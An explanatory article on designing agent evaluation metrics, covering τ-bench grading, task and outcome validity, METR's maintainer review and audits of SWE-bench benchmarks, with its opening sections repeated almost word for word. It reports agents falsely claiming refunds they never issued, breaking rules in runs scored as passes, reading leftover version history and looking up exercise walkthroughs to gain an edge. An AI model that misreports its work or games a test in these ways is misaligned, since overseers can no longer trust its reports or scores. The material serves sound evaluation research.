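# Agent evaluation metrics that are consistent, diagnostic and hard to game

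## Agents, outcomes and the three things asked of a metric

An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text, joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Agents answer customers, repair code and book travel. Their actions leave results that people can check, such as a changed database, a code patch or a reservation. To evaluate an agent, people give it tasks, check the results and turn those checks into numbers. A metric is the rule that produces the number. Developers use these numbers to compare models and to see whether an update has made a product worse, and companies use them to decide how much an agent may do unsupervised.

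Many published results come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks used to give different agents the same test. The headline figure is usually the average success rate. Its meaning depends on how the tasks were graded, how many times the agent tried each one, and whether anyone could raise the score without completing the tasks.

### A refund, from request to verdict

In an invented example, a customer writes to a shop that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. A language model alone could only write a reply. The software around it, called the *scaffold*, gives the model functions for looking up orders and issuing refunds, passes the database results back to it, and keeps the exchange going until the conversation ends. The agent is the model and the scaffold together, so changing the scaffold makes a different agent, which may score differently even with the same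 model.

The *task* consists of the customer's request, a database in a known starting condition (kettle delivered, $54 paid by card), the shop's refund policy, and a rule for judging the result. A *run* is one attempt by the agent, and its *trajectory* is the full record of that attempt, including every message, tool call and reply from the database. The *outcome* is the observable result, here the contents of the database when the conversation ends. The *grader* turns the outcome into a pass, a fail or a number. For the kettle, a few lines of code can check that $54 was refunded to the original card and that no other order has changed. For other tasks, the grader may be a suite of software tests, a person, or a second language model acting as a judge. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "trial" for a run and "transcript"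 for a trajectory.

The shop is a simplified copy of a well-known benchmark. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built simulated retail and airline service desks in which a language model plays the customer. They wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one correct final database. Their grader multiplies two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

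The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, such as the amount she would save. The run fails if either factor is 0.

### Why check the outcome, and what the check misses

An agent's own report is poor evidence, which is one reason to check the database. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) sorted 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by their closing messages. One airline agent said a $686 refund had gone to the customer's card, but the database had no record of it. In the airline and retail domains, 45% to 48% of failed runs ended with a false claim like this. In a telecom domain, where the simulated customer can inspect the state independently, only 3% did.

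The other reason is that a task usually has many acceptable routes. An agent can find the kettle order by its number or through the customer's account, and can ask her one question or four. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes final-state evaluation, in which any trajectory that ends in the target state counts as correct. Anthropic's engineers report that requiring specific tool calls in a set order produced brittle tests, because agents regularly found valid approaches that the designers had not anticipated.

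However, an agent can reach the correct final state without any skill. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran a trivial agent that returns empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks. In some of those tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. The empty agent passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model of the period, passed about 35%. In the kettle shop, an agent that crashed on the first message would pass whenever a customer asked for a refund after the deadline.

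An outcome check also misses broken rules and some side effects. Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start that passing might be "necessary but not sufficient". An agent could issue a return without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires, and the database would look the same. Their comparison covers the whole database, so it catches an unwanted change to someone else's order, but it could not catch an email that sent the customer's address to a stranger.

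How often a successful run breaks a rule depends on who checks and which rules they check. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) had GPT-5 read τ-bench trajectories from three models and concluded that 27–78% of the reported successes contained a hidden violation. Those shares depend on GPT-5's judgement. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated cases of helping patients obtain care and used ordinary code to check permission and evidence at every action. Of the 921 runs that reached all the required outcomes, 254 (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. This figure is more reliable because code checks the rules, although a language model still translates the agent's requests into actions that the code can check.

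## Agents, outcomes and the three things asked of a metric

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Agents answer customers' questions, fix code and book travel. Their actions leave results that people can check, such as a changed database, a code patch or a reservation. To evaluate an agent, people give it tasks, check the results and turn those checks into numbers. A metric is the rule that produces the number. Developers use these numbers to compare models and check whether an update has made a product worse, and companies use them to decide how much an agent may do unsupervised.

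Many published results come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks used to test different agents. The headline result is usually the average success rate. Its meaning depends on how the tasks were graded, how many times the agent tried each one, and whether anyone could raise the score without doing the work.

### A refund, from request to verdict

An agent is a language model together with its *scaffold*, the software around it. Suppose a customer writes to a shop that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The model alone could only write a reply. The scaffold gives it functions for looking up an order and issuing a refund, passes the database's results back to it, and keeps the exchange going until the conversation ends. The same model with a new scaffold is a different agent, which may score differently.

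The *task* consists of the customer's request, a database in a known starting condition (kettle delivered, $54 paid by card), the shop's refund policy, and a rule for judging the result. A *run* is one attempt by the agent, and its *trajectory* is the full record of messages, tool calls and database replies. The *outcome* is the observable result, here the contents of the database when the conversation ends. The *grader* is whatever turns the outcome into a pass, a fail or a number. For the kettle, the grader can be a few lines of code that check for a $54 refund to the original card and confirm that no other order has changed. For other tasks, it may be a suite of software tests, a person, or a second language model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "trial" for a run and "transcript" for a trajectory.

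The shop is a simplified copy of a well-known benchmark. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built simulated retail and airline service desks in which a language model plays the customer. They wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one correct final database. Their grader multiplies two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, such as the amount she would save. The run fails if either factor is 0.

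### Why check the outcome, and what the check misses

An agent's own report is poor evidence of what it did, which is one reason to check the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) sorts 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by their closing messages. In one run, an airline agent said a $686 refund had gone to the customer's card, but the database had no record of it. In the airline and retail domains, 45% to 48% of failed runs ended with a false claim of this kind. In the telecom domain, where the simulated customer can check the state independently, only 3% did.

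The other reason is that a task usually has many acceptable routes. An agent can find the kettle order by its number or through the customer's account, and can ask her one question or four. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle as final-state evaluation, in which any trajectory that ends in the target state counts as correct. Anthropic's engineers report that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order were brittle, because agents regularly found valid approaches that the designers had not anticipated.

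The drawback is that an agent can reach the correct final state without any skill. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined a trivial agent that returns empty responses to τ-bench's airline tasks. Some of those tasks ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. The empty agent passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark appeared, passed about 35%. In the kettle shop, an agent that crashed on the first message would pass whenever a customer asked for a refund after the deadline.

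An outcome check also misses broken rules and some side effects, as Yao and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced their grader. An agent might issue a return without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires, and the database would look the same. Their grader compares the whole database, so it catches an unwanted change to someone else's order, but it would miss an email that sent the customer's address to a stranger.

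Estimates of how often successful runs break rules depend on how the runs are checked and which rules are included. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 to review τ-bench trajectories from three models and concluded that 27–78% of the reported successes concealed a violation. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated cases of helping patients obtain care, using ordinary code to check permission and evidence at every action. Of the 921 runs that reached all the required outcomes, 254 (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. This figure is firmer because it relies less on a language model's judgement, although a language model still translates the agent's requests into actions that the code can check.

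Some broken rules do no harm. Most of the permission failures in BABA-Bench concerned the patient's consent, which matters. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) lists violations in τ²-bench runs that got a perfect score, such as sending text to the customer in the same message as a tool call, or adding up two prices without the required calculator. A shop might reasonably care about the calculator rule and ignore the one about messages.

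Cheating is even harder to detect from an outcome, because a copied answer can be identical to one the agent worked out itself. NIST, the US standards agency, found in its own evaluation logs that models had looked up walkthroughs for cybersecurity exercises online.

Evaluators can keep the outcome check and add a few conditions on how the agent reaches the outcome. Anthropic's example grader for a refund request requires a resolved ticket and a processed refund in the database. It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. A language model separately scores the tone. Each added condition catches failures that the other checks would miss, but the grader can also misjudge that condition.

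### From outcome to decision

When an agent finishes a run, it leaves an outcome. A grader turns the outcome into a verdict, a formula combines many verdicts into a score, and someone acts on the score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) lists the possible actions as deploying or blocking the agent, giving it more or less autonomy, sending cases to human review, and rolling back a change.

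A grader can accept bad work (a *false pass*) or reject good work (a *false fail*), and whether it has done either can be debatable. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Whether that verdict was a mistake depends on whether the airline would have wanted its agent to use the loophole. Zhu and colleagues define two conditions that an evaluation should ideally meet. Outcome validity means that the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test. The empty airline agent's pass violates task validity, because the agent has no knowledge of ticketing rules.

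A score can mislead even when every run is judged correctly. El Filali and Bedar warn that files or cached data left over from earlier runs can help or hurt many later runs at once, so 25 runs can provide far less evidence than 25 independent runs would. A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. The March 2026 release of τ²-bench added judgements by a language model to the scoring of retail tasks and changed some tasks without changing their identifiers. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) therefore labels every τ²-bench result with its release and compares results only within the same release. A reader who compares a 2025 retail score with a later one without checking the releases may be comparing results from two different tests.

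The last link fails when a score is accurate but doesn't measure what matters for the agent's intended use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but it may be unacceptable as an autonomous system, because nobody would catch its failures before they reached the customer.

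### Consistent, diagnostic, hard to game

A *consistent* metric gives the same agent nearly the same score each time the evaluation is run. Without consistency, a developer who sees the refund agent's score rise from 60% to 66% after an update cannot tell whether the agent improved or the score just fluctuated. A consistent score can still be uninformative, as with the empty airline agent, which would presumably score close to 38% every time.

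A *diagnostic* metric separates failures that need different repairs. Under BABA-Bench's strict score, which requires both the right outcomes and a valid procedure, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6 each passed 52.5% of their runs. Opus reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of runs and lost 29 percentage points to broken rules, while Grok reached them in 66.0% and lost 13.5 points. A developer would work on permissions and evidence for Opus, and more on reaching the required outcomes for Grok, but could not tell this from the shared 52.5%. A single score also hides differences among Advani's failed runs, where an agent that admits it cannot issue a refund receives the same zero as one that claims to have issued it.

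A *gaming-resistant* metric still measures what it was meant to measure when someone optimises for it. Suppose that every customer in the shop's test set deserves a refund. A developer who tunes the agent against that set will end up, even without intending to, with an agent that scores 100% but also refunds customers who don't deserve it. Anthropic warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization" and recommends testing both cases where the agent should act and cases where it should not. Agents can also find such shortcuts on their own, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST treats resistance to gaming as a condition of measuring anything, and says that tasks and scoring must capture the evaluator's intent and resist exploitation by the models being tested.

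These properties can conflict. Secret tasks are harder to tune against, but developers cannot learn much from failures they cannot read.

### Two senses of consistency, and two agents

The word "consistency" also describes agents. A metric is consistent when its score is stable, whereas an agent is consistent when it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on repeated runs of the same task. Rabanser and colleagues call this property of agents outcome consistency, and Yao and colleagues had it in mind when they proposed pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed.

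A metric and the agent it measures can each be consistent without the other. If the refund agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs this week and 61 of 100 next week, the measurement is stable but the agent is erratic. If the agent writes the same correct refund every time but a language-model judge accepts it only on some days, the measurement is inconsistent even though the agent is steady.

An invented pair of agents shows what is at stake. Each attempts the same five tasks, five times each.

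| Task | Agent A: runs passed | Agent B: runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All | 15 of 25 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

The 60% average hides differences in how the two agents can be used and fixed. A shop could give agent A the first three kinds of request and send the other two to its staff, but it couldn't divide agent B's work this way because B might fail on any request. A second attempt would probably not help with A's failures but would often fix B's, provided someone noticed that the first had failed. A's developer has two tasks to investigate and should first check whether they are solvable. According to Anthropic, when a strong current model never passes a task over many runs, the task itself is most often broken. B's developer knows the agent can do every task and has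 to find out what changes between runs. Five runs are few, though, so some of this contrast could be due to chance.

Milder versions of this contrast appear in real results. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 both averaged 52.5% on BABA-Bench, with three runs at each of its 47 simulated cases. Opus passed all three runs in 13 cases (27.7%) and Grok in 18 (38.3%). Grok looks steadier, but a difference of five cases is weak evidence for choosing it, given how wide the 95% intervals for the two averages are. Vasudevan and colleagues put them at about 42% to 63% for Opus and about 40% to 65% for Grok.

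## Choosing an outcome that stands for the task

Comparing two agents by their pass rates assumes that a pass means a finished task. The task's author has to make that true by defining a success condition, which specifies what the grader checks and what it accepts. For example, a program cannot check the goal "the customer gets her refund" until someone decides which records count as a refund, what must stay unchanged, and when to check.

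### Writing a success condition

The table works through the procedure for the kettle, with a few invented details added to the shop's policy.

| Step | The kettle refund |
|---|---|
| State the goal | The customer gets back the $54 she paid, because the kettle arrived cracked and she asked within 30 days |
| List the acceptable end states | One $54 refund to the original card, or separate refunds for kettle and postage that add up to $54 |
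| List the forbidden side effects | Refunds above $54 in total; a change to any other order or customer; a message containing her details to any other address |
| Decide when to observe | After the conversation closes, so that a refund the agent issues and then cancels does not count |
| Reset the environment | Load a fresh copy of the database and an empty mail log before every run |
| Compare the instruction with the check | Confirm that the agent's policy document contains the 30-day limit and the original-card rule |

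Anthropic's test for the goal is that two experts, working independently, should reach the same verdict on a result. If two shop managers would disagree about how to handle a cracked kettle reported on day 31, the task author has to decide the policy before writing any check.

The list of accepted end states should include every one that a correct solution can produce. Yao and colleagues avoided the need for a list by writing tasks with only one correct final database, but that is hard to do well. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that even the revised τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without a fixed right answer. If the list is too short, correct solutions are marked as failures. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…".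 The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the grading and the ambiguous tasks, although a less restrictive scaffold also contributed. Graders can also accept failed attempts when the condition for success is too loose. CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on websites, counted one type of attack as successful if a SLEEP command appeared in the database log, whether or not the database had executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

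To catch side effects such as a misdirected email, the kettle check has to cover the mail log as well as the database.

The same work can pass or fail depending on when it is graded. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired coding benchmark, each agent had 50 minutes per task, and the grader judged whatever code existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs and still passed 65 of them. A rule that required the agent to finish and submit would have failed those 65. The grader also needs to check the right thing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes MedAgentBench, a simulated medical-records system that reports an agent's update as "accepted and executed successfully" although no record changes. The grader then scores the agent's message, so it can establish that the agent wrote a good request but not that the record is right.

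In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous runs. Resetting the environment between runs would have prevented this. Outside resources need freezing too. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relied on live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

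The last step is to compare the instruction with the check, which is easy to neglect because the task's author already knows what the check requires. One SWE-Bench Pro task asked agents to scan installed Mac applications and fall back to the directory name when an application's own name was unreadable. Two agent setups reported "Sample.app", as instructed, but the hidden test expected "Sample". Dan and colleagues repaired such tasks by requiring the instruction to state every behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the original programmer implemented it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then wrote a solution from the revised text alone, and they accepted the repair only if that solution passed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar thought experiment, in which a task is at fault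 if most of five competent developers would fail the tests after reading only the instruction.

The author can then test the finished condition on results already known to be right or wrong. Across the 642 tasks in their release, Dan and colleagues confirmed that the reference solution always passes and an empty submission always fails. For the kettle, a correct refund made by hand should pass, while doing nothing, refunding $45 or paying a different card should fail. Requests after the 30-day limit need an extra condition, because a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and so could a crash. Requiring the agent to tell the customer why it refused would stop a crashed agent from passing.

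### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues' two conditions form a chain:

agent has the ability ⇔ agent completes the task ⇔ grader returns a pass

Task validity is the equivalence on the left, and outcome validity is the one on the right. Either can fail while the other holds. If a website limits how many requests an agent may make, a capable agent cannot finish, and even an accurate grader will record a failure that doesn't reflect the agent's ability. If the environment works but the tests cover too little, the agent can submit a broken solution and pass.

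The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues helps people who build or use benchmarks check task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Ten items concern the task, including whether the environment is clean, whether the agent is isolated from the answers, and whether an automatic solver can complete the task. The outcome items depend on the type of grader. For a state check, they include whether the list of correct states is complete, whether the check also covers irrelevant parts of the environment, and whether the target state is too complex to reach by a trivial change. Thirteen items concern reporting, such as publishing the score of an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found task-validity problems in seven, outcome-validity problems in seven, and reporting weaknesses in all ten.

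The boundary between task validity and outcome validity is less clear than the chain suggests. Zhu and colleagues introduce the τ-bench tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing as a failure of task validity, but their detailed findings list them under the outcome item about trivial target states. The fix is the same either way. The checklist counts also give little idea of severity, because each item is worth one point whether the flaw shifts the benchmark score by one point or thirty. The checklist is more useful as a list of places to look for flaws. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses it this way, going through its own design part by part and naming the lack of a human-researcher baseline as the main gap.

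### What different outcomes can show

| Outcome | What it can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | Recorded changes, including unwanted ones | Anything the environment does not record; how the agent got there |
| Answer matching | Whether a short answer equals the expected one | Correct answers in another form; lucky guesses |
| Test suite | How code behaves on the tested inputs | Untested inputs; whether people can read and maintain the code |
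| Rubric, applied by a model or a person | Qualities without an exact answer, such as clarity or tone | Anything the criteria leave out; verdicts can also vary |
| Later human decision, such as accepting a patch | Whether someone responsible for the product wanted the work | Faults that person did not check for |

Many questions have more than one right answer, which is a problem for answer matching even though it looks like the safest of these. One task in BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, is to find details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one correct query returns both and another returns only one. Zhu and colleagues point out that comparing results with a single reference query can therefore reject a valid answer. Using a language model to compare answers is more flexible but introduces new mistakes. For one question in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark,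 the expected journey time was 63 minutes. The agent answered with two legs of 45 and 8 minutes, which add up to 53, and the judge model accepted it.

A test suite checks only the cases its authors thought of. SWE-bench gives an agent real bug reports from open-source Python projects and grades its patches with hidden tests. In one report, the plotting library seaborn mishandled missing values when fitting a curve. The test removed values from the same rows of both variables, so a patch that dropped missing values from each variable separately passed. That patch raises an error when the two variables have different numbers of missing values.

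Later human decisions reflect what people want from the work, but people accept work they have not fully checked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted patches in which coding agents claimed to make software faster. At the main workload, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 showed no significant gain or made the software slower. Of the 28 patches whose tests were examined, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests gave maintainers no evidence of a speed-up.

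### METR's comparison of tests and maintainers

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a direct comparison of two of these outcomes. The study examined whether the people who maintain the software would accept patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened for fairness.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch, though METR concedes that they might have guessed. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason. For the main analysis,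 METR assumed the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent judges, so METR measured that too. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had really accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

adjusted rate = share of patches accepted ÷ 0.68

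A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The test score needs no such adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

After the adjustment, the test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. They rejected some patches over style or project standards, but others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. METR found a similar gap when it counted as accepted any patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to acceptance, so minor objections do not seem to explain the result.

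The choice of outcome greatly affects forecasts built from such scores. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because few tasks in the benchmark are long. METR also found that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls this weak evidence because it depends on which models are included.

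The 24-point gap is not a limit on what the agents could do, because each agent submitted one attempt and could not revise it after feedback, as human developers usually can. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the objections. The review conditions were also artificial, in ways that could widen or narrow the gap. Maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and might have recognised the old human patches, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, so the 68% is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way, and METR's intervals do not include this uncertainty. A substantial gap seems well established for these models and projects, but its exact size is uncertain, and newer models may do better.

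### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

METR's study mainly concerns tests that accept work they should reject. Tests can also reject correct work, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports how often this happens among the hardest tasks. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. In the new study, it audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team verified any problem they flagged.

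They found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One task asked for Python type hints to appear in diagrams, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the instruction. A correct solution with any other function name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the instruction did not mention. One original patch for the mathematics library sympy had fixed three problems. The instruction described one of them, and the tests checked all three.
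- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a model often failed, where broken tests are bound to be more common. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. The sample is also poor evidence about overly lenient tests, since a task whose tests pass bad patches would rarely have entered it. The selection of often-failed tasks partly explains why the figure is so much higher than METR's, whose maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected patch on only 1 of 27 tasks. METR had not chosen those patches at random either. If wrongful rejections are more common than it assumed, its 24-point gap is somewhat too large.

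OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training, and recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task repeatedly, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers assessed each task, forming their own view before seeing the automated analysis.

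The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The defects were tests that were too strict or covered too little of the requested feature, and instructions that left out requirements or misled the agent. The two reviews differed most on thin test coverage, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both totals exclude any defects in those tasks.

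OpenAI's models are ranked on these benchmarks, so it benefits when failures turn out to be the benchmark's fault. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* noted that OpenAI published the second audit in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol. But both audits also embarrassed OpenAI, which had built one benchmark and recommended the other.

Better evidence comes from Scale AI, whose interest is opposite to OpenAI's. Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them (66%). That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's, because about half of the 480 had faults in the grading software or the environment. Unstated requirements, contradictions between instruction and tests, and insufficient tests affected 190 tasks (26%), close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent-assisted review. Before the repairs,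 every agent setup failed 18 of 27 tasks whose instructions the engineers later corrected. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

### The cost of a richer outcome

A developer might accept all this but still object that richer outcomes are impractical to measure. Tests run in minutes on every version of an agent, while maintainers are scarce and expensive and can't be part of an automated pipeline.

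Much of the work, however, is done only once, when someone writes or repairs the task. The 23 engineers who worked through the 200 flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro needed 404 hours, or about two hours per task, and every later evaluation benefits. Automation can reduce the work further. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a system that compares a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment without running any agent. But in Dan and colleagues' audit, examining failed runs exposed 39 suspect tasks that a comparison of the documents had missed. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), AI agents audit the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and draft repairs, but leave the decision to the maintainers.

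The objection is stronger against adding conditions without limit. Suppose a refund check has five conditions, each of which wrongly rejects 2% of good runs, and the mistakes are independent. Together they reject 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%, of good runs. A condition about tone may not be worth the good runs it rejects if the shop mainly cares whether the right amount reached the right card.

How much the outcome needs to capture also depends on the decision it will inform. METR objects to reading a 60% score as 60% of real problems solved, but not to using benchmarks to compare models. A shop choosing between two versions of its refund agent can run the database check on every conversation and have a manager review a random sample of the passes and failures. If the shop wants to let the agent issue refunds unsupervised, the manager needs to review a larger sample, because the shop then has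 to know how often a pass is wrong.

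## Measuring the grader's own errors

A manager who reviews a sample of the refund agent's passes is checking the grader as well as the agent. A grader's *false-pass rate*, a, is the share of bad runs it accepts, and its *false-fail rate*, b, is the share of good runs it rejects. Anyone who knows both rates can estimate the agent's true success rate from its reported score.

### From the observed score to the true one

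Let p be the agent's true success rate and q the share of its runs that the grader passes. The passes consist of good runs that the grader accepts, p(1 − b), and bad runs that it lets through, (1 − p)a:

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Collecting the terms in p gives q = a + p(1 − a − b), and therefore

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

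Suppose the grader passes 60% of the refund agent's runs, with a = 0.10 and b = 0.15. Then p = (0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.15) = 0.50 / 0.75, or about 0.67, so the agent's estimated success rate is higher than its score. In 300 runs, it would have done 200 correctly. The grader would pass 170 of those and 10 of the 100 bad runs, which makes 180 passes, or 60%.

The denominator, 1 − a − b, is called Youden's J and measures how well the grader separates good runs from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs equally often. If a and b are the same for two agents, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by J. The agents stay in the right order, but with J = 0.75 a real gain of 8 points looks like 6.

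The grader can rank agents in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them. Suppose it wrongly fails 15% of good runs from each of two agents. The first agent succeeds 60% of the time, and its failures are obvious, so the grader wrongly passes 5% of them (a = 0.05). The second succeeds 55% of the time, but its failures look convincing, so the grader wrongly passes 20% of them (a = 0.20).

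First agent: 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.53

Second agent: 0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.20 ≈ 0.56

The worse agent gets the higher score. Correcting both scores with the average false-pass rate, 0.125, gives estimates of 0.56 and 0.60, which are still in the wrong order and slightly further apart. To rank the agents correctly, an evaluator has to measure the grader's error rates separately for each agent.

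### Testing the grader on known solutions

Some errors are cheap to find because they show up before any agent runs. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the official graders of several benchmarks on solutions whose correctness they could establish independently. For the kettle refund, their method adds valid alternatives to the correct, empty and wrong refunds already suggested as tests:

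| Test solution | Kettle example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Refund $54 to the original card | Pass |
| Do nothing | End the conversation without acting | Fail |
| Near miss, with one step removed or one value changed | Refund $53, or refund $54 to another card | Fail |
| Valid alternative | Look the order up twice, then refund $54 correctly | Pass |

The set of test solutions also needs testing. Zhang and colleagues deleted one check at a time from a grader and required at least one test solution to expose each deletion. Whenever a verdict differed from what they expected, they checked by hand whether the grader or the test solution was wrong.

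The test on τ²-bench covered 146 airline and banking tasks. On 89 of them, the grader judged every test solution correctly. On another 33, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near miss, and it caught an average of only 53% of the near misses per task. The remaining 24 were all airline tasks in which the reference solution changes nothing in the database. On 23 of these, doing nothing earned full marks, so τ²-bench still has the flaw that Zhu and colleagues found in the original τ-bench.

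Zhang and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench show why someone has to examine the accepted solutions by hand. The reference solution worked in their setup on only 33 of the 66 tasks, so they left out the rest. They made 133 altered versions of the working solutions, for example by cutting off the last quarter of the script, multiplying a number in an output file by 1.1, or deleting a record. The official tests accepted 44 of these, but only 10, on 6 tasks, broke a requirement that the tests did not check. Of the other 34, 15 had the same effect as the reference solution, because the cut had removed something like a printed message, and 19 still met every requirement of the task. If the 89 rejections were all correct, the tests accepted about 10% of the bad solutions. Counting all 44 accepted versions as errors would have put the failure rate at about one in three.

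That 10% is not the false-pass rate for a real agent, since agents rarely fail by multiplying a number by 1.1. These tests are more useful for finding requirements that the grader doesn't check. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose graders Zhang and colleagues consider the strongest they examined, the reference patch still earned full marks on 36 of 106 tasks after one block of its changes was deleted.

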